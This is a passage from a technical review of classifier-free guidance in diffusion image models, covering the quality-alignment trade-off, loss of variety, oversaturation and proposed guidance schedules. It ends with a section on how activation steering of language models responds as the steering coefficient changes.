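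The comparison with the frontier assumes that each guess is the exact average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, which trained networks only approximate. In tests on artificial data with known answers, a fully trained network that made both predictions came close to the exact result, but an under-trained one overestimated a KL divergence by 44 per cent. The formulas for the sampler's own gain and cost do not need exact predictions.

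The formulas require a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, note that modern implementations typically use a deterministic sampler instead. The frontier still limits the pictures from a deterministic sampler, but the formulas cannot show how close those pictures come to it. The measured curves therefore describe a less common way of running these models.

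All the reported sums also stop at a noise level of about σ = 3, where the noise is roughly three times as large as the variation in the picture. Below that level, errors in the learned predictions are hard to distinguish from real differences in fine detail. The implicit classifier can already pick the right class out of ten 58 per cent of the time at σ = 3, so much of the content is settled by then. But a fault confined to fine texture would barely affect the sums.

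The gain has a more serious weakness as a measure of prompt match, because guidance acts directly on the score that defines it. Metzer and colleagues therefore tested the implicit classifier on 300 real ImageNet photographs from ten classes. It named the right class for up to 91 per cent of them, and many of its errors were between two breeds of cat. This shows that the score responds to what is in a picture, but the study includes no human ratings, so it doesn't establish that people would see a closer match at a higher gain.

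They also checked the cost against DINOv2, an image network not used to generate the pictures. In all 100 ImageNet classes tested, both the cost and the distance between DINOv2's features for guided and unguided pictures grew with every increase in strength. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, the two measures ranked the strengths in the same order for 28 of 30 prompts.

The name "perception cost" can mislead, however, because pictures don't necessarily look worse as it rises. It measures distance from the model's own unguided output, so improvements increase it just as defects do. In the sweep by Ho and Salimans, moving from s = 0 to s = 0.3 cut FID by two-thirds, even though any such change has a positive perception cost.

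### The gap between the sampler and the frontier

For the zebra class of DiT-XL/2, the sampler fell short of the ideal frontier at every strength tested. At s = 2, the final pictures had a cost of at least 10.1 nats, compared with 3.9 nats for an ideal tilt with the same gain. At s = 4, the cost was at least 43 nats, compared with 11 nats for the ideal tilt. Stronger guidance therefore has a higher cost both because the frontier gets steeper and because the sampler moves further from it.

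The results for other requests were similar but not always as clear. The formulas give the cost of the sampler's whole path from noise to picture, and this can exceed the cost of the final pictures alone. Metzer and colleagues put an upper limit on the excess. Up to s = 2, the excess was too small to explain the gap in any of the ten DiT-XL/2 classes. At s = 4, it could have explained the whole gap for volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets. For two prompts on FLUX.2 4B, a zebra in a snowy forest and a corgi riding a bicycle in space, some of the gap remained at every strength.

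Stopping the calculation at a different noise level changed the size of the gap but did not remove it. In four classes where the calculation continued down to σ = 2, ordinary guidance missed between 25 and 65 per cent of the gain possible for the same loss of quality. The tradeoff users see when they raise the guidance scale therefore comes partly from the sampler, and some modified samplers recover part of the lost gain.

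### Different curves for different requests and models

Alignment improves much more for some requests than for others when the model moves the same distance from its ordinary output. Among the DiT-XL/2 classes, goldfish gain alignment early, because their recognisable features appear while the output is still close to ordinary. Coral reefs gain it slowly, and the model has to move far from its ordinary output before it strengthens the picture by adding more coral.

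Sample pictures compared at the same number of nats show the same pattern for other classes. By 25 nats, the "football helmet" picture has changed from a cluttered scene to a player wearing a helmet, and by 175 nats the helmet fills the frame. The "volcano" picture starts as a snowy mountain and begins to erupt only at 110 nats. Each sequence follows a single starting noise, so the pictures illustrate the measured curves but are not separate evidence for them.

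In Stable Diffusion 1.5, unusual prompts were easier to strengthen than ordinary ones. "A dog in space" gained more in prompt match than "a dog" for the same loss of quality. Metzer and colleagues suggest that an unusual scene may leave more room for improvement. However, the pattern differed between models when they added details one at a time to "a photo of a zebra in a snowy forest", beginning with pilot goggles and a wooden sled. In FLUX.2 4B, the longer prompts generally gained more for the same loss of quality, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the gain mostly fell after the goggles were added.

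The curve measures the gain over the same prompt without guidance, so a high curve does not mean that the model has drawn everything in the prompt. A prompt that the model handles badly without guidance can gain a lot and still end up wrong. When the prompt asked for the zebra to pull the sled, FLUX.2 often put the zebra on the sled.

For the prompt "a photo of a zebra", the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model surprisingly had a higher curve than the 9-billion-parameter one, meaning that it gained more alignment for the same loss of quality. The smaller model showed zebras in natural surroundings, while the larger model put them on plain white backgrounds. Metzer and colleagues hypothesise that the higher curve reflects this visual advantage, since photographs of zebras usually include a landscape.

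This is plausible, but the evidence is one prompt with 64 runs per model at each strength. Each curve also relies on that model's own implicit classifier, so the curves could differ because the classifiers score pictures differently, and not only because the pictures differ. Separating these explanations would require scoring both sets of pictures with the same outside judge, and preferably with people as well.

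For users, the variation between prompts matters more than the ranking of the models. A default such as w = 4 scales the difference between two predictions, and that difference depends on the prompt. The same setting can therefore change the image slightly for one prompt and drastically for another.

### How variety disappears

A prompt narrows the range of pictures a model produces even without guidance. Metzer and colleagues measure this baseline as the KL divergence of unguided prompted pictures from unprompted ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 0.7 nats for "a photo", 4.0 for "a photo of an animal", 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever. They compared these figures with how often each subject appears in COCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs. Animals appear in 20 per cent of its pictures, dogs in about 4 per cent and golden retrievers in 0.03 per cent. Across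 41 prompts, the baseline rose roughly in line with the negative logarithm of this share, with a slope of 0.91 (exact agreement would give 1). The baseline is therefore a rough measure of how small a part of the world's pictures the prompt selects.

Guidance then reduces coverage further. For an ideal tilt, this loss equals the gain plus the cost. For an ordinary sampler, it equals the gain plus the cost over the whole sampling path. In the made-up example with a constant disagreement of 10, the loss would be 15 nats at s = 1 and 40 nats at s = 2.

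Losing coverage differs slightly from producing pictures that look alike. At mild guidance (s = 0.5 and s = 1), the calculated loss had a rank correlation of only 0.46 to 0.53 with the fall in the Vendi score for the ordinary sampler, but 0.75 to 0.79 for pictures from the ideal tilt. When Metzer and colleagues followed single classes from s = 0 to s = 4, the calculated loss put the strengths in the same order as the Vendi score in 28 of 30 classes. The calculated loss is therefore more reliable for comparing guidance strengths on one request than for comparing different requests.

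The Vendi score also levels off at a floor, because guidance can fix the content of a picture while pose, viewpoint and background still vary. The height of this floor depends on the class. In a fitted curve, the part of the score above the floor shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.11 × coverage lost), so a loss of 10 nats leaves about a third of it. The value 0.11 depends on the network used to compare the pictures.

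The corgis and houses described earlier fit a wider pattern. In FLUX.2 4B, samples for every prompt became more alike as w rose from 1 to 13, but at different rates. Metzer and colleagues ranked twenty prompts by coverage loss at w = 6.25 in FLUX.2 4B and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In both models, views of scenery lost the least and kept varied framing, light and layout. The prompts with the greatest loss each produced samples that repeated a single composition. Most of these prompts described composite scenes, a category that included a hedgehog wearing a crown on a throne made of pizza.

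Jin, Shi and Gu explain how guidance reduces variety during sampling. They model the pictures that fit a prompt as several clusters, some more common than others. For the prompt "a dog", one cluster might be retrievers on grass and a rarer one poodles indoors. Early in sampling, noise hides the differences between clusters, so the prompted prediction points towards their weighted average. Guidance strengthens this pull, and most runs move nearer the common cluster. As the noise falls, each run settles into the closest cluster. Guidance speeds up this movement but does not change which cluster the run reaches. The rare cluster is still reachable, but few runs are close enough to reach it. In the last stage, guidance draws the runs within each cluster closer together, which removes small differences between them.

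Their proofs cover only simplified distributions, some with just two clusters, but experiments on real image models agreed with two of the predictions. Strong guidance in the early steps reduced the overall variety of the pictures. To test the late steps, they started runs from identical noise and added small disturbances partway through. Very strong late guidance made the runs converge on nearly identical details.

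If rare clusters disappear first, guidance will tend to remove the kinds of pictures that were already uncommon among those that fit the prompt. Ho and Salimans raised a related concern in 2022, that losing diversity could do harm where some parts of the data are underrepresented.

The starting noise also affects variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) measured the distance between the prompted and unprompted guesses at the first step, for ten starting noises on each of 1,000 prompts. Prompts with a larger average distance produced less varied pictures, with a rank correlation of −0.4, so part of the loss of variety is predictable before sampling begins. Metzer and colleagues add up this same distance over the whole run. When Li and colleagues chose starting noises with a smaller distance, the pictures became more varied at the same guidance scale.

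Guidance seems to reduce variety more than matching the prompt requires. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) presents a method that alters the model's internal representations during sampling. At every guidance scale tested, the method substantially improved recall, the share of the real pictures' range that the generated ones cover, while barely changing the CLIP score, which measures prompt match.

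## Why strong guidance oversaturates images, and what delays it

Strong guidance damages individual images as well as reducing the variety among them. Colours become unnaturally vivid, contrast becomes harsh, and bright areas such as a lit face can lose detail. Compositions become simpler and start to repeat. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) also reports that, at the highest guidance scales, flat patches of colour replace smooth shading, textures look washed out, and objects have incoherent outlines.

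*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) measures two of these faults. It measures saturation as the average colourfulness of the pixels, from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour, and contrast as the standard deviation of the pixel values in a greyscale copy. Images can be seriously damaged without having high average saturation. When Jiang and Ma ran Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an older text-to-image model, with only eight sampling steps, saturation at w = 19 was 0.31, below the 0.33 of real photographs. But the score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, had fallen from 0.21 at w = 7 to −0.38.

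Preference models can also give damaged images higher scores. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), the HPS v2 preference score for SDXL pictures of an astronaut riding a horse rose from 31.5 at w = 5.5 to 32.6 at w = 20, although the pictures were getting visibly worse. This is probably because preference models learn from people's choices, and people tend to prefer vivid colours. With 50 sampling steps, the ImageReward score also kept rising up to w = 20, so the number of steps affects the guidance strength at which a model's score starts to fall.

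### Why colours become extreme

One explanation is that guidance pushes samples to the edge of the class. The tilt favours pictures that make the prompt easy to guess, and these are often extreme examples. Suppose a single number, such as the redness of a sunset, describes each picture. Unprompted pictures follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and pictures that fit the prompt are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Unprompted pictures are rarest at the top of that range, so the score log(p_c/p_u) is highest at 1.5. At s = 10, the tilt makes a value of 1.5 about 500 times as likely as a value of 1, so nearly every sunset would be close to the reddest in that range.

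The tilt itself causes this effect, so a better sampler can't remove it. But the effect doesn't explain why colours usually become more vivid, since it should also make a foggy street greyer.

Real samplers add distortions. Jiang and Ma tested guidance on ten points around a circle, with a "prompt" that made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. An ideal tilt would keep those four equally likely, because they all have the same score. With ordinary guidance at w = 9, the rarest of the four appeared a tenth as often as the most common. The two outer points, which border the less likely ones, had almost vanished. They derive an exact formula for the distribution that a deterministic guided sampler produces. It multiplies the ordinary prompted distribution by a factor that depends on the whole path from noise to picture. The formula's predictions differed from the sampled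 frequencies by about 2 percentage points or less in total.

Another explanation is that guidance overshoots. Early in sampling, the prompted guess is close to the average picture for the prompt. Jin and colleagues study a mathematical model in which the unprompted guess is then close to zero. The guidance formula therefore sets a target of w times the average, so at w = 7 the target is seven times as far from zero as it should be. They prove that early in sampling, guided runs are on average closer to this target than unguided runs. This increases the norm of the array, and larger values generally mean more extreme colours and contrast.

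Later steps can correct some of the overshoot, especially if there are many. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, saturation at w = 9 was 0.59 with 5 steps and 0.48 with 20. Even with 20 steps, it remained well above the 0.28 they measured at w = 3 with 10 steps.

Real models oversaturate images even though, in theory, overshoot should disappear in high dimensions. As Jiang and Ma summarise it, Pavasovic and colleagues showed in 2025 that guidance recovers the correct prompted distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, but produces errors in the mean and variance when the number is finite. The intuition is that a picture with enough independent features can be classified even through heavy noise, so the prompted and unprompted guesses soon agree and guidance has little difference to amplify. Real models use arrays of thousands of numbers, but neighbouring values are closely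 related and many prompts overlap, so the infinite limit probably describes these models poorly.

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute oversaturation to a gradual build-up in the low frequencies, which are the broad areas of colour and shape in a picture, as opposed to edges and textures. Small changes in the same direction add up, while larger changes that alternate in direction tend to cancel. Suppose a patch of sky starts at a brightness of 0.5, where 1 is white, and the model adds 0.002 at each of 20 steps. The patch ends at 0.54. If guidance multiplies each addition by 15, it ends at 1.1, which is brighter than white.

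Removing the high frequencies during sampling did not prevent oversaturation in Song and Lai's example pictures, so the low frequencies seem responsible. The evidence that build-up in slowly changing regions causes it is weaker. Setting those regions to zero relieved oversaturation in the examples. But when Song and Lai reduced guidance only in the slowest-changing regions of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, saturation at w = 10 was 0.44, the same as with ordinary guidance. It fell to 0.37 when they extended the reduction to most of the picture. The size of the reduction changed too, so this was not a clean test, but it suggests that weaker low-frequency guidance in general caused most of the improvement.

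The overshoot and low-frequency explanations partly describe the same process. The early guesses are blurry averages, so they differ mainly in broad areas of colour, and exaggerating that difference increases the norm.

### How the damage depends on timing

Early guidance has the most influence on colour and layout. In the formula that Jiang and Ma derive, the weight of each moment is w − 1 times the rate at which the training process adds noise. In a standard noise schedule, that rate is 200 times as high at the noisy end as at the clean end, so a constant w has a much larger effect early in sampling than late.

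Jiang and Ma tested the effect of moving guidance towards the later steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 while keeping the total the same. At an average guidance strength (w) of 23, dividing the guidance by the noise rate cut saturation from 0.47 to 0.31 and improved FID from 82 to 73. Moving guidance even later cut saturation to 0.26 but worsened FID to 88, and textures began to look unnatural. They attribute the loss of quality to errors in the network's noise estimate, which have a larger effect when little noise remains.

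*Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues, 2025) reports a matching pattern in the difference between the two guesses. The low-frequency part of this difference dominates early and shrinks during sampling, while the high-frequency part grows. Late guidance therefore acts more on detail and less on colour.

### Telling a better trade-off from a stretched scale

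Any method that weakens guidance will reduce saturation. If a repair at w = 15 produces the same pictures as ordinary guidance at w = 7, it has only rescaled w. A repair is a real improvement if it gives better pictures at the same prompt match, or if its best result is one that ordinary guidance can't reach at any scale. No repair can beat the ideal frontier, but ordinary samplers fall short of it, so they can be improved. Many papers compare methods at the same nominal w, which doesn't distinguish a real improvement from a rescaling.

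*Guidance Matters* offers a partial solution, which is to compare each method with ordinary guidance of matching strength. It calculates an effective guidance scale from how far the method moves the noise estimate along the ordinary guidance direction, then runs ordinary guidance at that scale. To demonstrate the problem, the study includes a method designed to look like an improvement without being one, which blanks out random words in the prompt to get a weaker prediction to push away from. On one set of prompts, this method beat ordinary guidance at w = 5.5 in 57 per cent of comparisons, but in only 48 per cent when ordinary guidance ran at the method's effective scale of 8.3. Of the eight methods tested on SDXL, only Z-Sampling, which alternates denoising with steps back towards noise, won at least 60 per cent of these matched comparisons on all three prompt sets. The comparisons were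 scored by automated metrics, most of which are biased towards strong guidance.

### Intervals and schedules

Interval guidance applies guidance only at middle noise levels. Jin and colleagues compared it with constant guidance and with their own schedule, which rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. At w = 9 with ten steps, interval guidance had a saturation of 0.19 and an FID of 28.4, compared with 0.57 and 39.0 for constant guidance. Much of the improvement came from the same w having a weaker effect under interval guidance, since constant guidance already had an FID of 28.3 at w = 3.

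It is fairer to compare each method's best scores across w = 3 to 9. The best FID was 28.3 for constant guidance, 27.9 for the interval and 27.7 for the rising-and-falling schedule. The best ImageReward scores, in the same order, were 0.89, 0.73 and 0.95. Both schedules increased variety, but their highest CLIP score was 0.319, compared with 0.322 for constant guidance. The interval thus increased variety but lowered the preference score, while the rising-and-falling schedule improved slightly on constant guidance in most respects.

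Jiang and Ma found interval guidance much less useful. At w = 23 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its FID was 111, compared with 82 for constant guidance. They gave every schedule the same total guidance, so interval guidance had to use a w of about 38 during its active steps. Matching the total is consistent, but like matching w, it doesn't ensure that the schedules have equal effects.

Their own schedule, DG-CFG, follows from the formula for the guided distribution. It divides guidance by the noise rate and reduces it near both ends of the process, where the picture is either almost pure noise or almost finished. In their results for three models, DG-CFG at a nominal w of 11 happens to give almost the same saturation as constant guidance at 7:

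| Model | Guidance | Saturation | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Constant, w = 7 | 0.258 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 67.7 | 5.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DG-CFG, w = 11 | 0.256 | 31.27 | −0.03 | 68.8 | 5.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Constant, w = 7 | 0.248 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 67.5 | 5.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DG-CFG, w = 11 | 0.247 | 31.36 | 0.21 | 70.1 | 4.97 |
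| SDXL | Constant, w = 7 | 0.180 | 31.82 | 0.21 | 72.9 | 4.84 |
| SDXL | DG-CFG, w = 11 | 0.179 | 32.03 | 0.32 | 73.5 | 4.74 |

ImageReward is slightly better with DG-CFG, while FID and variety are slightly worse. At these strengths, the schedule mostly stretches the scale.

DG-CFG has a clearer advantage at higher strengths on SDXL. Constant guidance never exceeded an ImageReward score of 0.21 at the strengths tested, while DG-CFG reached 0.42 at w = 19, with a higher CLIP score and nearly the same FID as constant guidance at its best. However, the Vendi score fell from 4.84 to 4.62. β-CFG, a simpler hump-shaped schedule, achieved much of the same benefit. It reached an ImageReward score of 0.35 at w = 11, with a better FID than either of the other methods.

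All these figures come from eight-step sampling, which makes overshoot worse. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at w = 23, DG-CFG beat constant guidance on ImageReward by 0.36 with 8 steps but by only 0.05 with 32. Its most practical benefit may be speed, since at that strength it reached an FID of 75 in 8 steps, while constant guidance needed 12.

### Adaptive projected guidance

Adaptive projected guidance (APG), the method that Sadat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the difference between the prompted and unprompted guesses into two parts. The parallel part points in the same direction as the prompted guess, so adding it multiplies every value in the guess by the same factor:

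1 + (w − 1) × (length of the parallel part ÷ length of the prompted guess)

If the parallel part is 5 per cent as long as the guess, adding it multiplies the guess by 1.15 at w = 4 and by 1.7 at w = 15, much like turning up the contrast on a screen. The perpendicular part changes the content. In the APG paper's example pictures, adding only the parallel part raised saturation and barely affected quality, while adding only the perpendicular part improved quality without oversaturation. APG therefore shrinks or removes the parallel part. It also limits the length of the whole difference and subtracts some of the push from earlier steps. These changes add negligible computation.

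At w = 15 on SDXL, APG cut saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and FID from 26.3 to 25.4. At w = 4 on DiT-XL/2, it cut FID from 19.1 to 9.3 and raised recall from 0.35 to 0.56, while precision fell from 0.92 to 0.89. Both methods used the same nominal scale in each comparison.

Results from the later frequency study suggest that APG improved DiT-XL/2 mostly by making a given w act like a lower one. In that study, Sadat and colleagues ran ordinary guidance at a strength typical of practice, presumably well below 4, and got an FID of 9.3, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.54, almost exactly matching APG at w = 4. The evidence for APG is better on EDM2-S, another class-label model. At w = 4, both methods had a precision of 0.85, but recall was 0.62 with APG and 0.48 without it, so APG covered more of the range of real pictures at the same fidelity.

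APG may weaken prompt match. In *Guidance Matters*, APG at a nominal scale of 15 scored 56.0 per cent on GenEval, an automated test of whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear. Ordinary guidance scored 55.8 per cent at w = 5.5 and 59.6 per cent at about 14. This could be another stretched scale, with APG at 15 acting like ordinary guidance at a lower setting, or the differences could be noise, since ordinary guidance at about 16 scored only 56.5 per cent in the same study. APG also lost most comparisons scored by HPS v2, but that result is hard to interpret because HPS v2 gives saturated pictures higher scores.

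Projection helps less when the sampler takes few steps. At w = 9 with ten steps, Jin and colleagues measured a saturation of about 0.57 both with and without APG. Their time-varying schedule cut it to 0.30. Removing the parallel part from each step apparently does not correct an overshoot that has already happened.

### Separate strengths for colour and detail

Sadat and colleagues (2025) studied frequency-decoupled guidance, which uses a low scale for low frequencies and a higher one for high frequencies. When they raised each scale separately, stronger low-frequency guidance caused most of the oversaturation and loss of variety, while stronger high-frequency guidance improved precision and left recall almost unchanged. But low-frequency guidance also produced most of the improvement in prompt match, so reducing it weakens the match.

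Some of the reported gains for frequency-decoupled guidance come from unequal comparisons. For text-to-image models, the study sets the ordinary guidance scale equal to the new method's low-frequency scale, which gives the new method more guidance in total. Two other comparisons are more informative because the CLIP scores are equal. On SDXL, frequency-decoupled guidance and interval guidance both scored about 32.8 on CLIP, but frequency-decoupled guidance scored 0.60 on ImageReward and interval guidance scored 0.44. On SDXL-Lightning, a distilled model, frequency-decoupled and ordinary guidance both scored 32.4 on CLIP, with ImageReward scores of 0.67 and 0.57. This looks like a real improvement in quality at the same prompt match, unless ImageReward's bias toward strong guidance explains it. The new method also adds a second scale to tune and slightly lowers precision on most of the models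 tested.

Song and Lai keep a single scale but reduce low-frequency guidance wherever it changes little from one step to the next. They compare methods at nominal scales of 5, 10 and 15. On SDXL, their method at w = 10 had an FID of 90.9, a CLIP score of 17.14 and a saturation of 0.31. Ordinary guidance at w = 5 had almost the same results (91.4, 17.13 and 0.31), so their method allowed a higher scale but hardly improved the trade-off. The trade-off did improve on Stable Diffusion 2.1. At w = 10, both methods had a CLIP score of 16.64, but Song and Lai's lowered FID from 37.4 to 34.0 and saturation from 0.35 to 0.30. They acknowledge that their method may also weaken useful information, because low frequencies carry more than colour.

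### Choosing the starting noise

Li and colleagues' method, DivIn, changes the noise from which sampling starts and leaves the guidance rule unchanged. It moves a random starting point in the direction that reduces the distance between the model's prompted and unprompted guesses. It also pulls the noise values slightly towards zero and adds fresh noise, so that the result still resembles the noise the model normally starts from. One adjustment increased the time per picture by about 3 per cent.

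On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DivIn raised recall from 0.50 to 0.57 and the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69, while precision fell from 0.833 to 0.825. Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the adjustment and the settings of the methods they combined it with, and found that DivIn gave more variety at a given level of quality. This is better evidence of an improved trade-off than a comparison at one setting. Stronger adjustments still reduced quality: at a recall of 0.61, precision was down to 0.807.

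Interval guidance alone achieved nearly the same recall as DivIn, 0.56, and combining them raised it only to 0.58, so their benefits overlap. The main experiments measure variety, quality and prompt match but not colour. A smaller first push might reduce overshoot, but the later steps would still use the full guidance scale.

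## Steering vectors: how the response changes with the coefficient

An image sampler applies guidance dozens of times, but a steering vector usually acts at a single layer of a language model. This makes the response curve simple enough to derive mathematically, at least for a simplified model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the curves and compare them with those of eleven real models.

### Building the vector

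To build a vector for joy, Taimeskhanov and colleagues have Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model, write 500 texts that show joy. They also need 500 texts that don't, which can either express the opposite concept or be whatever the target model writes from an empty prompt.

They run all the texts through the target model and record the activation of every token at one layer. They average these activations over the tokens in each text, and then over the texts in each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

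v = average for joyful texts − average for the other texts

Averaging cancels most details specific to individual texts, such as their subject, but keeps any consistent difference between the sets, intended or not. If the joyful texts had more exclamation marks, the vector would probably add exclamation marks too.

To steer the model, they add the vector to the activation h at the same layer, at every position in the prompt:

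h ← h + αv

The later layers then take the changed activation as input. The method needs little data, since vectors built from only ten texts per set gave similar response curves.

The size of the push depends on both α and the length of v, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales v to a length of 1 before setting the strength as a fraction of the length of h.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

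In the simplified model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from any other concept. The model stores one activation per context and has no attention or normalisation.

Steering this model multiplies each token's probability by exp(α × M), before normalisation, where M is the token's log-odds as defined earlier. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Differentiating gives

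rate of change of a token's probability = its probability × (its M − average M)

where the average is over the steered distribution. A token therefore becomes more likely as long as its M is above average. But the average also rises with α, as it does for any tilt. It climbs from the lowest M in the vocabulary towards the highest and passes every value in between once. Each token's probability peaks when the average reaches that token's M.

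Suppose that four words could come next, and that "happy" and "ecstatic" belong to the target concept:

| α | "report" (M = −1) | "and" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | Average M | Target words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 1.97 | 0.86 |
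| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 2.34 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 |

The word "and" peaks at about α = 0.33, and "happy" peaks at about 1.5. Off-target tokens always peak before target tokens because their M is lower. "Ecstatic", which has the highest M, keeps rising, while "report", which has the lowest, falls throughout.

This suggests a useful middle range of α, where off-target words are becoming less likely but several target words still share the probability. Above that range, the model's vocabulary shrinks to a few extreme words. The range varies with the prompt. If a prompt already makes joyful words likely, the average M starts higher and passes each word's M at a smaller α.

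### The S-curve and the rise in cross-entropy

The last column of the table traces an S-curve. If P is the total probability of the target words, then

rate of change of P = P × (1 − P) × gap

where the gap is the average M among target words minus the average among the rest. The product P × (1 − P) is small when P is near 0 or 1 and largest at one half, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With a constant gap, it would be an exact logistic curve. In the example, the gap stays between 2.6 and 2.9, so the curve is close to logistic. In general the gap can vary more, which stretches parts of the curve. It can't make the curve turn down, because the gap is always positive.

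In this model, the probability of a concept other than the steered one goes to zero at both large positive and large negative α if none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M. For example, strong steering towards joy and strong steering away from it could both bring the probability of geography close to zero.

The quadratic rise in cross-entropy near α = 0 also follows from the slope of the cross-entropy. This slope equals the average M at the current α minus the average M at α = 0, averaged over contexts. It is zero without steering and at first grows in proportion to α.

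At large α, the average M approaches its maximum and the slope of the cross-entropy approaches a constant, which is 3.39 nats per unit of α for the context in the table. Cross-entropy therefore rises without limit in the simplified model, unlike in a real transformer.

### Why a real transformer levels off

Each layer of a transformer first normalises the activation, which means rescaling it to a standard size. The layer computes an update from this rescaled copy and adds it to the original activation. Because the copy has a standard size, the update stays bounded even when α is enormous. At the end of the network, the activation is

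h + αv + R

where R is the sum of the updates from all later layers. Only αv can grow without limit. A final normalisation then removes the overall length, which leaves little except the direction of v.

Suppose v has length 1 and two prompts give activations of length 10 that point in opposite directions, both at right angles to v. At α = 10, the steered activations are 90 degrees apart. At α = 100, they are 11 degrees apart, so the next-token predictions will be similar. As α goes to infinity, the model's predictions approach the same distribution after every prompt. This distribution may spread probability over several tokens, and its cross-entropy on ordinary text is high but finite.

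Output can break down long before this limit. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) steers models along the directions of single neurons. In Qwen and Llama models, text collapsed into repetition or scrambled words once the added vector was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation. In Gemma, it collapsed when the vector was 0.31 times as long as the activation, which the study links to Gemma's activations being concentrated near a single direction.

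The tolerable steering strength also differs between layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied the same set of coefficients, scaled by activation length, at layers 22 and 24. Activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, so the added vectors were too, and the text lost coherence. A coefficient that works at one layer may therefore fail two layers later, even when it is scaled by activation length.

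### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. At each strength, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The measured concept probability is the share of completions judged to contain the concept. They also calculated cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

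One test of the token predictions followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Steering towards joy favoured "happiness", "laughter" and "ecstatic", and steering towards lying favoured "thieves" but also "truth". Since nearly all the tokens in the main plots were related to the target, the results are only weak evidence that off-target tokens peak earlier.

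Steering at middle or late layers mostly gave an S-curve in concept probability. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2 than in other models. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens that became likely were less often related to the concept.

Punctuation caused some of the departures from the S-curve. For certain layers and concepts, a hyphen or full stop became the most likely token over part of the coefficient range, and the output degenerated. This can't happen in the simplified model, where only target tokens have a positive M. In a real model, a vector built from joyful texts can also favour a punctuation mark.

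The judge was instructed to count any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so these curves measure control but not coherence. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar results, but a small model without instruction tuning was unreliable.

Cross-entropy matched the theory more consistently. In every model, it was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large positive and negative α.

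### Where the S-curve breaks down

Yes-or-no questions allow a more exact test, because researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The probability of the persona's answer changed almost linearly with α between −1 and 1, and the effect tapered off beyond that range, forming an S-curve. The whole curve fit between −3 and 3 for three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others.

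The study also put up to 128 example answers from the persona into the prompt. The examples and the vector had additive effects:

log-odds of the persona's answer = a × α + b + g × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of examples, and a, b, g and k are fitted to the data, with k less than 1. More examples shift the S-curve sideways, so a coefficient that barely changes the answers when the prompt has few examples can reverse them when it has many. At steering coefficients left out of the fit, the formula's predicted average probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones.

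At larger coefficients, the share of probability on the persona's answer moved towards 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt. The levelling-off in real transformers could explain this. If the output no longer depends on the question, the model gives every statement the same answer. That answer matches the persona's half the time, because the persona would answer "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the rest.

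Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The log-odds between them rose linearly with the coefficient, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. The combined probability of the two answers, which they use to measure whether the model still responds sensibly, was highest near zero and fell in both directions. They found similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead and varied the size of the change, so this pattern is not specific to steering vectors.

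They propose that ordinary activations occupy a limited region and that the later layers can't reliably process activations outside it. They therefore multiply the linear effect of steering by a factor that shrinks with distance from this region. The resulting formula explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in most cases. However, it has nine adjustable numbers, including separate rates of decline for positive and negative coefficients, and the distance is inferred from the curve, so the close fit is only modest support for the explanation. The idea is compatible with the effect of normalisation and could explain why quality starts to decline well before the vector overwhelms the prompt.

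### Separating angle from length

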